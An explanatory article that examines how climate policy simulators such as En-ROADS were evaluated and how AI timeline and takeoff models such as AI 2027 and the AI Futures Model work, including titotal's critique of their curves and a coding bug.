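The evidence for each of these differences is fairly weak. The p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if En-ROADS had no effect, ranged from 0.007 to 0.047. With nine ratings to test, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, which none of them reached. Still, if En-ROADS had no effect, one would expect fewer than one of the nine results to fall below 0.05, and seven did. Some of the changes are therefore probably real, but the experiment can't show which.

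The clearest effect was on confidence. Students who had used En-ROADS agreed much more strongly than the control group that such tools helped them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones, especially if they had explored with extra information. A student's group accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers (a partial eta squared of 0.20), which is a large effect, although the question was about tools that the control group had not had a chance to use.

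Eight minutes with the simulator made people feel better at judging policies but did not change how they judged real ones. The researchers showed everyone nine proposals from the 2021 Glasgow climate summit and the German government's coalition agreement, and the average ratings were about the same in all four groups, including the control group. Students' sense of urgency, concern about climate change, and motivation to act did not differ significantly either.

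The study could have missed modest effects. For these questions it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of f = 0.21, where differences between groups explain about 4% of the variation in answers. That equals a shift of about half a standard deviation if all three En-ROADS groups moved equally far from the control group. For ratings of single policies, the threshold was a difference of 0.43 standard deviations between two groups. The control group had also seen a solution to the task, so the experiment measured what moving the sliders adds to seeing a solution. That is probably less than what En-ROADS adds for people who haven't seen one.

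### Guided workshops

Most other studies of these simulators have looked at workshops. In the game *World Climate*, participants play delegations at a United Nations climate summit, and a facilitator playing the Secretary-General enters their pledges into C-ROADS. In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) report that in their experience the first round of pledges always falls short, often leaving about 3.3°C of warming. The facilitator then explains the bathtub analogy, and the delegations negotiate again.

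The researchers surveyed participants before and after 39 of these sessions in eight countries. Feelings of urgency rose by 0.38 standard deviations, knowledge of accumulation and of climate impacts by 0.35 each, intention to act by 0.28 and hope by 0.20. People whose sense of urgency grew more also tended to report a greater intention to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to intention. If these gains are real, the Hagen experiment was too small to detect effects of that size reliably, so its results do not show that the simulator is useless without the role-play.

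The Climate Action Simulation is a similar game that uses En-ROADS, with delegations from industries and governments. In 2020 Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues matched before-and-after surveys from 173 of 344 student participants in five sessions. The students became more worried about climate change and felt more empowered. Before the game, 99% already believed that climate change was happening.

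The largest study of leaders, *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues, March 2026), covered 37 workshops and role-plays with 949 participants. About 290 of them completed matching surveys, and the researchers interviewed 42. The hosts included the US State Department, a German energy company and a Harvard programme for city and state officials. Participants became better at identifying which policies are effective in En-ROADS, and they felt more empowered to help. Most interviewees reported climate-related actions they had taken or planned, such as setting an internal carbon price or shifting investments.

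None of these three studies had a control group. In *World Climate*, participants answered the second survey between a few minutes and several days after the session. That gap limits the influence of outside news but is too short to show much about whether the gains last. A facilitator had just spent up to three hours urging participants to solve a crisis, and some probably gave the answers they thought the facilitator wanted. Those who disliked the session may also have skipped the second survey. Only 42% of the *World Climate* participants provided usable answers, and MIT Sloan reports that about 32% of leaders completed both surveys.

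In 23 of the 39 *World Climate* sessions, participants had also signed up for an activity or course about climate change, while the other 16 sessions were part of unrelated programmes. The team checked its results for the effects of this self-selection and of missing surveys. Gains were at least as strong among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, so the game does not seem to work only on people who already favour climate policy.

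The developers ran the evaluations themselves. John Sterman of MIT and Andrew Jones of Climate Interactive, who helped to build both simulators, co-wrote all three studies, and members of the project team led 30 of the 37 leaders' sessions. The same people built the model, decided what counted as a correct answer and usually taught the session. The results may still be right, and the team published its *World Climate* data for others to check.

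In a randomised trial with 1,845 students at French universities, those who attended a three-hour interactive climate workshop were 7 percentage points more likely than a control group to support costly policies, such as a tax on beef. The effect may have lasted at least six weeks. By contrast, *Exploring role playing as a tool for climate change engagement*, a summary of research with students by the Austrian institute ZSI, reports that a single role-play did not significantly change broader beliefs about climate change. A trial that compares a whole workshop with nothing would still not separate the effect of the simulator from that of the discussion around it. That would take a third group that held the same negotiation without the computer.

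The developers know that stated intentions are weak evidence. In *Can simulated climate action motivate real-world decision-making?*, they described a plan to compare what leaders say and do in public before and after using En-ROADS. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* (2026) includes a 2024 master's thesis by Lucia Cheney, a co-author of the leaders' study, on the public statements of politicians who had used the simulator. The announcements of the leaders' study rely on surveys and interviews.

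### Learning a system and accepting a model

It is easy to tell whether someone understands the bathtub analogy. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rises whenever emissions exceed removals, just as the water in a bathtub rises whenever the tap runs faster than the drain. This is true however C-ROADS is designed, so a person who learns it from the simulator has learned something about the real climate and could also have learned it from a textbook.

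Even questions of this kind can be flawed. Among 30 MBA students, the share who agreed that carbon dioxide in the air would stabilise if people burned dramatically less fossil fuel fell from 73% to 50% after the Climate Action Simulation. The researchers seem to have counted this as better understanding. But plants and oceans absorb about half of current emissions, so a cut of more than half could well stop the rise, at least for a time, and the students who agreed had a good case.

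The leaders' survey listed nine policies and asked participants to choose up to three as the most effective. No one has tried these policies at full strength worldwide, so the researchers took the correct answers from models, mainly En-ROADS. A participant who switched from tree planting to carbon pricing was counted as having gained knowledge, but the same switch would appear if the participant had simply accepted what the simulator displayed, whether or not it was true.

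The Hagen results show how much this matters, because students there often moved away from the answers the developers consider correct. The workshop column below combines online and in-person sessions.

| Policy | Hagen users' view, compared with the control group | Change in share of workshop participants choosing it | Developers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | More effective | Up 30 points | High impact |
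| More efficient buildings | Less effective | Up 14 points | High impact |
| New zero-carbon energy | More effective | Down 3 points | Low impact |
| Capturing or removing carbon | More often picked as the strongest | Down 6 points | Low impact |
| Planting trees | No clear difference | Down 30 points | Low impact |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the questions differed. Workshop participants could choose only three policies, so those who added carbon pricing had to drop another. That may be why the share choosing electric transport fell by about 13 points, even though MIT Sloan lists electrification among the proven solutions.

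Still, the same simulator shifted people's views in different directions on buildings, new energy and carbon removal. The Hagen researchers suggested that students were frustrated to see each slider do so little and put their hopes in carbon removal instead. The task may be another reason, since the IPCC's pathways to 1.5°C also rely on carbon removal. In the workshops, a facilitator was there to explain the results. This seems to have steered people away from carbon capture mainly in person, where the share choosing it fell by 16 points, while online it rose by 3 points.

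Facilitators end the Climate Action Simulation by testing one policy at a time. If the group has missed the target, they help it find a combination that works, such as better efficiency, a carbon price and cuts in other greenhouse gases. Rooney-Varga, Kapmeier and colleagues write that this discussion "leads to the conclusion that no single policy is sufficient". That conclusion is probably right, but participants reach it partly because the session is designed to lead them to it. The surveys cannot distinguish what participants worked out for themselves from what they were shown.

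Most people learn about the climate by trusting experts, and there is nothing wrong with accepting a good model. Some of En-ROADS's rankings also have support from outside the model. People emit about 20 times as much carbon dioxide as they remove, even counting the forests they plant and manage, so planting trees can't solve most of the problem. But the low rating for research into new energy sources depends much more on assumptions about how quickly companies could build new power plants.

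The ranking also leaves out political feasibility. A mayor may think a high carbon price would be the best policy but has no chance of passing. If the mayor therefore chooses efficient buildings and electric buses, the survey records less knowledge of carbon pricing, even though the mayor may understand the situation well.

### Criticism of En-ROADS's assumptions

*Interactive Graph of Climate Change Intervention Effects + Reflections*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can, listed lessons from playing with En-ROADS. Reducing deforestation did little, technological optimism was probably excessive, and carbon pricing was one of the top priorities "if you believe their models". A commenter told the user not to believe the electricity part, which is the part of the model that matters most for carbon pricing. The commenter said it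 relied on projections by the International Energy Agency, which had underestimated renewable energy for years. By the commenter's figures, the agency expected about 50 gigawatts of new solar power in 2018, and the world installed more than 110.

The commenter trusted most of the rest of the model, but thought that correcting the electricity part could change the conclusions about carbon pricing and technology. It is unclear how the ranking would change. If solar power gets cheap without any policy, emissions are already lower and a carbon price has less to cut. But a carbon price also works better when people have a cheap alternative.

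The criticism applied to a version from about 2020, and the developers update the model almost every month. The starting point has probably changed too. In 2020 the opening scenario led to 4.2°C of warming by 2100, partly because the developers had calibrated it to high-emissions scenarios such as RCP8.5. MIT Sloan now expects about 3.3°C under current policies. People who played the game before 2020 therefore learned how much each policy could achieve in a world nearly a degree hotter than MIT Sloan now projects.

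The developers have responded to doubts about their assumptions in general, though not to this commenter. Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Technical Reference* compares the simulator's results with those of larger integrated assessment models, including those used by a network of central banks and financial supervisors, and finds that they agree well. The developers also publish their equations, and users who doubt the assumptions can change many of them.

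Comparing En-ROADS with larger models is useful because it can expose a mistake that only En-ROADS makes, but it is much less likely to expose mistakes the models share. If they had all underestimated solar power, they would have agreed and still been wrong. Researchers who study integrated assessment models have also criticised them for representing climate policy mainly as a single carbon price, so it is not very surprising that a simulator calibrated to such models ranks carbon pricing near the top.

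Opening the "Assumptions" view helps only users who know which assumptions to doubt. The forum user added the caveat "if you believe their models", but did not notice the electricity projections until a stranger pointed them out. Researchers could measure how often users miss such assumptions by giving two groups versions of En-ROADS with different assumptions about the cost of solar power. If both groups came away equally confident in different policy rankings, much of what the workshop surveys count as knowledge would be trust in the model.

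## How AI timeline and takeoff simulators work

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Users of an AI timeline simulator move sliders to see how that date changes, much as users of En-ROADS see how a temperature curve changes. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating its own research to far exceeding human ability, and the word also refers to the speed of that change. A model of either one needs a threshold, such as the amount of computing it takes to train an AI that can do every job, and a rule for how quickly AI companies approach it.

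### From the brain to the benchmark

Early forecasters used the human brain's computing power as the benchmark for AI. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and projected when computers would match it. In 1988 he projected 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asked how much computing it would take to train a brain, not just to run one. Cotra's median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Cotra combined better algorithms and bigger computers into one measure, effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a company trains on three times as many chips, with software that needs half the computing for the same result, its effective compute is six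 times as large. The later models all use this measure.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept the brain-based threshold but let AI that can do some of the work speed up the rest. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. Closing that gap took a median of three years in the model, so effective compute had to grow more than 20-fold a year. It could grow that fast because people invest more as AI becomes more useful, and because AI takes over more of the research on chips and software. With Davidson's own settings, AI could do every cognitive task by about 2040.

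Davidson's Full Takeoff Model was also the first of these models with a public playground. The research group Epoch AI built the website and described it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Visitors could enter their own parameters, read a summary of 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, and compare it with a second set of runs that used a more aggressive guess about the finish line. Kokotajlo was already involved, and wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*.

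Cotra and Davidson both estimated spending and chip prices well but algorithmic progress badly. They assumed that algorithms improve 30% a year, while Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, put the real rate at 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain and 200% to a 59,000-fold gain.

In March 2025 Epoch AI released *GATE* (2025), a model with much more economics in it. Epoch AI calls it an integrated assessment model, the name economists use for DICE. The threshold for full automation is still based on the human brain. Research on hardware and software drives progress towards it, and investors decide how much to spend on computing and how to split it between training new AI and running existing AI. Building too quickly costs investors extra, because chip factories take time to expand. With median parameters, the model reaches full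 automation in 2034.

### The AI 2027 models

A month later, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a scenario with two supporting models. The timelines model used a benchmark, METR's measurements of time horizon, as its reference point instead of the brain. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

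The model forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's whole programming staff if every programmer were as good as the best one and worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 copies of each. In one version, AI reached this level when its time horizon had grown long enough, and progress sped up as AI did more of the research. With median parameters, this version gave a date of January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon came faster than the last, and September 2028 if the doublings came at a steady pace.

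The takeoff model started from the superhuman coder and listed further milestones up to superintelligence. For each gap between milestones, the builders estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI and how much AI would speed them up. A gap that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes them ten times as fast. This speed-up grows as AI improves, and in the model each doubling of it took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes three and a half, and an endless series of doublings would take about 17 months in total.

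The scenario's 2027 date did not come from these models. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, and that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 later would have meant a lot of rewriting. The group used the takeoff forecast to space out the milestones, but otherwise the two models served mainly to explain the group's reasoning. By publication, the group's medians were somewhat later than 2027, though they still considered it the single most likely year.

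### From effective compute to automated coding

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, simulates both timelines and takeoff. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counted 33 parameters in it and wrote a version with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's version is a good introduction to the larger one.

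Kwa estimated that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, was growing 13-fold. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in AI research. In both models this share follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain.

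Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation requires 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. The middle of that range is about 17 times as much, which takes a little over a year if effective compute grows 13-fold annually. On a logistic curve, going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 times as long, or about five years if growth continues at the same pace.

The next step turns automation into speed. Kwa used the simplest rule:

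speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of tasks automated)

People spend all their time on the tasks that AI can't do yet, so the work moves at their pace. Automating a quarter of the tasks speeds up the work by a factor of 1.33, automating half doubles its speed, and a 20-fold speed-up requires 95% automation. The AI Futures Model gives slightly larger speed-ups, since finishing more of the automated tasks can make up slightly for the tasks AI can't do.

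The two models differ more at the top of the curve. Kwa's curve levels off at 100%, so AI gets ever closer to doing everything but never gets there. Kwa therefore gives a date for 99% automation, with a median in 2032. In the AI Futures Model, the curve levels off at 105% by default. No company can automate more than 100% of its coding, but the higher ceiling lets the curve reach 100%, the point at which AI can do all of the coding. The builders chose a ceiling above 100% because they think it unrealistic that people would keep an edge at some important coding tasks forever, though the extra 5% is fairly arbitrary.

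### Research taste and the feedback loop

Faster coding helps AI researchers only by letting them run more experiments, which also require computing power. The AI Futures Model therefore combines coding labour and experiment compute into a quantity called experiment throughput, with diminishing returns to both. By default, 100 times as much coding labour counts as only 10 times as much, because many programmers working in parallel get less done than a few working faster. Ten times as much compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. Coding labour also can't fully replace compute. The research speedup from unlimited coding labour is one of the least certain numbers in the model, with a 90% range of 2-fold to 201-fold.

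In the model, research taste is the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. The builders set it at 1 for the median human researcher and 3.7 for the best in a thousand, who therefore gets 3.7 times as much as the median from each experiment. The AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and researchers whose taste is worse than the AI's use the AI's instead.

AI raises the company's average research taste a little at first and much more later. By these numbers, an AI that matches the median researcher raises the average by about 12%, because the better half of the researchers gain nothing. When the AI matches the best researcher in a thousand, the average is about 3.4 times what it was without AI. The builders call an AI at this level that can also do all the coding a "Superhuman AI Researcher".

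The pieces then join into a loop:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

yearly growth of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

More effective compute improves taste and automates more coding. Both raise research effort, which improves the software again. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, researchers have to double their effort every time software efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

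### When each doubling comes faster

Suppose AI already does all the research and coding, and only software and research taste still improve. Let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. When software efficiency doubles, research effort rises by a factor of 2^m and difficulty rises by a factor of 2^β. The growth rate is therefore multiplied by 2^(m − β), so each doubling comes faster than the last if *m* is larger than β.

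A small difference in *m* can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. With β at 1 and *m* at 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings would take less than four years, so the model includes physical limits on how good software and taste can get. With *m* at 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and growth slows down unless something else, such as more chips, keeps it going.

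With Lifland's December 2025 settings, doublings sped up in this way in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling of the speed-up took 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time. Takeoff can still be quick without this acceleration because the companies keep buying chips. The median run went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in about five years. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional.

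Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a higher chance of acceleration. Its model starts at full automation of AI research, with an immediate speed-up of 2- to 32-fold and a median of 8, and progress then accelerates with a probability of about 60%. That estimate relies mostly on past data about how much faster software improved as research inputs grew, while the AI Futures Project based its answer on guesses about research taste. The two percentages are probabilities of slightly different things, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much the result depends on the approach.

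In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a delay to the feedback loop in its model. Researchers who find a better algorithm have to train a new AI with it before they benefit fully, and the first version left out this step. Including it lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff.

### Three numbers and a date

The loop shows how quickly effective compute grows but not how much of it an Automated Coder needs. In the December version, the builders estimated this from METR's time horizons and had to guess how long a horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo wondered at the time whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those two horizons are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years at one doubling every four months.

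The forecast also depends on whether the doublings speed up. When Kokotajlo switched to a steady pace in December and left the other settings alone, the forecast date for an Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

In August Lifland and colleagues therefore added a method that uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1, the extra speed, doubles at regular intervals. The simplest form needs three numbers. Kokotajlo used an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months, and a target uplift of 20x.

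The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that takes about 21 months from mid-August 2026, so an Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table repeats the calculation from the same start date with other numbers the group discussed.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Target | Doublings needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
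| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The 1.04x is the low end of the 1.04x to 1.2x uplift that a METR study found. Kokotajlo treated it as roughly a lower bound, because METR thought that programmers who expected AI to help them had been less willing to take part. The 4x is the average uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in an internal survey in April 2026, and they may well have overestimated it. Swapping one for the other moves the date by more than two and a half years.

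The target matters much less. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over time horizons, where plausible targets are many doublings apart.

Low values of uplift need careful measurement because, in this model, doubling a programmer's extra speed saves five months whether the programmer goes from 4% to 8% faster or from 2x to 3x as fast. Few studies of programmers are precise enough to reliably distinguish 4% from 8%.

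In the full AI Futures Model, the builders enter today's uplift and its current doubling time, which determine the shape of the automation curve. The program uses that curve to find the point where AI can do all the coding. Uplift also doubles faster near the end, partly because the curve is heading for 105% and partly because AI is accelerating its own improvement. With Kokotajlo's settings, the result is around the end of 2027, about five months earlier than in the three-number version.

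### Combining the three methods

The third method in the August version uses revenue. The builders fitted a curve that links the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year of progress. They then guessed a company's yearly revenue when it has just built an Automated Coder. They expect growth to slow, and use 5- to 7-fold a year as the current rate. At 6-fold, a hundredfold rise takes a little over two and a half years, compared with two years at tenfold.

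Each builder assigns a weight to each of the three methods, and the program mixes their results in those proportions. Suppose someone puts 60% on uplift, 20% on time horizon and 20% on revenue, and the methods give a 50%, 40% and 30% chance of an Automated Coder by some date. The combined chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% + 0.2 × 30%, or 44%. The real builders also give uplift the most weight, because they are surer of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of its time horizon or the revenue its owner would earn.

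With Kokotajlo's settings, the three methods gave nearly the same date, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak evidence, because one person chose the settings for all three methods and they all use the same projection of effective compute.

They then adjusted the results by hand. These were their forecasts for an Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
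|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months after the model's release, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Kokotajlo moved the model's own date by only a month, while Lifland moved it later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Halstead's settings gave a 70% chance by January 2030, but Halstead thought this was too confident and cut it to 60%. All three forecasts are conditional on companies going as fast as technically feasible, so they don't include the chance that a government slows AI down.

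### What the builders measured and what they guessed

The builders write that data support only some of the parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The best-supported inputs are METR's time horizons, benchmark scores and company revenue, which people outside the project measure and publish. But even these cover only the past, while the model projects computing power and staff decades ahead, well beyond any company's plans.

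The estimate of coding uplift is part measurement and part judgment. Measurements run from 1.04x to 4x, depending on who was asked and how, and Kokotajlo chose 2x by judging how to weigh them. The five-month doubling time is also a judgment. The survey answers alone gave about two months, which the group lengthened to 3.5 to correct for one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five out of respect for the views of other researchers, including Lifland.

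The numbers for research taste are mostly guesses. When someone questioned the scale that runs from the median researcher to the best, Lifland cited a survey with 12 responses and advised treating it with great caution. The group has started to get better evidence. Lifland's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves rose from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale because of a forthcoming test by P-Zero Research, a new organisation, while Kokotajlo's stayed at 3. This parameter strongly affects the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, which is the part of the model with the most dramatic results and the least data.

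### The November version

The group returned to the model in November 2026, after METR's report on the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group used a speedup from AI of about 1.7 times (2^0.8), which assumes that the effects of AI and the other causes multiply.

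Lifland and colleagues ran the existing model with the same parameter ranges and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the median of these runs, a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, that date moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly from May to November than in most of the runs they had first kept.

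Filtering is a sensible way to update an old model with a new fact. But the new date comes from parameter combinations that the builders had considered very unlikely, and they have not settled what the model got wrong. They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028.

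These dates are for AI that replaces AI researchers. People who expect slower progress usually argue that the step from there to AI that matches top experts in every field depends on things like collecting data outside AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this plausible but doesn't take a side, and points out that METR's report gives no evidence about that step.

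Other people now use the model to test policies. In November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new AI for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated this proposal in the latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers in the model keep using the best AI they already have, which is only slightly less capable than the one they are waiting for.

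## Hidden assumptions and narrow ranges in the AI simulators

The dates that come out of the time-horizon models depend heavily on the shape of one growth curve. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling then takes 3.6 months and the third about 3.2. Eleven doublings take about 27 months, compared with 44 at a steady pace, and twenty take 35 months instead of 80. Infinitely many take only 40 months:

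total time = first doubling time / share cut from each doubling = 4 / 0.1

In the simulation, AI can complete tasks of any length after 40 months, so a forecaster who thinks AI needs a very long time horizon to replace programmers gets nearly the same date as one who thinks a short horizon is enough.

The AI 2027 timelines model, described in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), includes a curve in which each doubling of the AI time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. With their median of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this curve a 40% to 45% chance of being right. They gave 45% to 50% to a steady doubling pace and the remaining 10% to doublings that slow down.

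The two forecasters disagreed widely about the target. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, about 80 times as long as the month and a half that Nikola Jurkovic chose. Starting from 15 minutes, AI would reach Jurkovic's target after 45 months and Lifland's after 73 if the doublings came at a steady pace. With the shrinking doublings, it would take 29 and 37 months. Lifland's range for the target went up to 1,200 years, and even that adds only about four months. (These figures leave out the model's other steps, such as AI speeding up its own development.)

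Unlike in the uplift method, the plausible targets here are far apart, and the difference between them is unimportant only because of the equation. The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last matters much more. At 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months, and at 15%, after 30. Every superexponential run in the April 2025 model used exactly 10%.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 models

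In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pen name, published the most detailed outside examination of these models, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The physicist worked through about 300 lines of code and corresponded with Lifland about it. Lifland replied in the comments the same day, and the AI Futures Project published a longer answer in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the criticism.

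titotal's main objection was to the shape of the curve. The date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, so it does not matter how capable AI is at the start. A Reddit user had cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, and the simulation still gave 2035 as the median year for a superhuman coder.

Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also raise the first doubling time, because an AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This is a good answer to the objection about the equation, but nothing in the code linked the two settings, so a user who changed only one would get a meaningless date without warning.

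titotal also found the reasons for the curve thin. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it really was, and the group withdrew the argument. Lifland conceded that the reasoning had been underdeveloped, but concluded after more thought that superexponential growth deserved more than the original 45%.

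Lifland gave two arguments. First, an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build it, the curve must bend upwards at some point. Second, long tasks depend more on planning and on noticing mistakes. These skills carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does, so each doubling of the horizon should get easier as tasks get longer.

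The first argument is sound if horizons measure the time that people take, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins, and the trend could stay steady until horizons are years long. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic were themselves unsure that horizons would ever become infinite. Lifland later tried to estimate the shrinkage from experience with coding projects, without looking at what the answers implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave about 7% per doubling, while comparing weeks with years gave 30%. No constant rate fits both. For the new model Lifland chose a median of 8%, noting that 30% fitted past data poorly and seemed too aggressive.

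It is also unclear which time horizon belongs on the curve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a horizon of years to decades at a 50% success rate on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, the horizon would be more like hours or days. Going from a working day to a working year takes eight doublings, or nearly three years at one doubling every four months.

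### A bug, a graph and six curves

The AI 2027 models included a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. In Lifland's settings it was about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives, and the code filled in the values between. titotal ran the formula backwards and got about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean AI had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic himself estimated that chatbots had sped up progress on algorithms by 3% to 30%.

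The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the extra speed, the multiplier minus 1, to grow by a constant factor, but the code applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87:

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Fixing this error alone moved the median date nine months later. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that it would have noticed it if it had tested the model against the past before publishing.

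titotal's complaint about the published graph was also correct. The AI 2027 website showed time horizons curving up to a superhuman coder in March 2027, and the caption said each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%. The curve did not come from the model at all. Lifland had intended to replace it with a real run and had not got round to it. Meanwhile Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, and Kokotajlo had both pointed to new test results that landed on the curve as support for their forecast, although Kokotajlo added that it was much too early to call.

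The group apologised, and later found a separate bug in the graph's code. It also argued that the original mistake had weakened its case, because the curve rose faster in 2025 than the model's typical run, and the new results would have looked more impressive beside that run. The group may be right, but results that match a separately drawn curve do not test the model.

The most important part of the critique is about fitting curves to METR's trend, which then had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves that looked almost the same over those points, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each of which fits the data if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some points, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' targets.

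| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The AI 2027 superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| A steady pace, as fast as in 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| A steady pace, as in 2019–25 | 2031 | 2035 |
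| Progress stalls at a horizon of ten hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not think them equally likely. The AI Futures Project said it liked this part of the critique and agreed with it. Fixing the bug made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, but the group called this largely luck. Test results through early 2026 kept to the faster pace of 2024–25, which counts against the fifth row. They could not show whether the doublings would go on getting shorter, and that is what separates the second row from the third. World3's scenarios had the same problem before 2020.

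The second AI 2027 model, which Lifland preferred, started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks designed by METR. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and estimated that AI would match the best human result in 2026. titotal found that the simulation used date ranges the forecasters had typed in and never used this curve. Jurkovic's median was earlier than the curve's date. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the ranges and that the write-up had listed them, and agreed to make this clearer.

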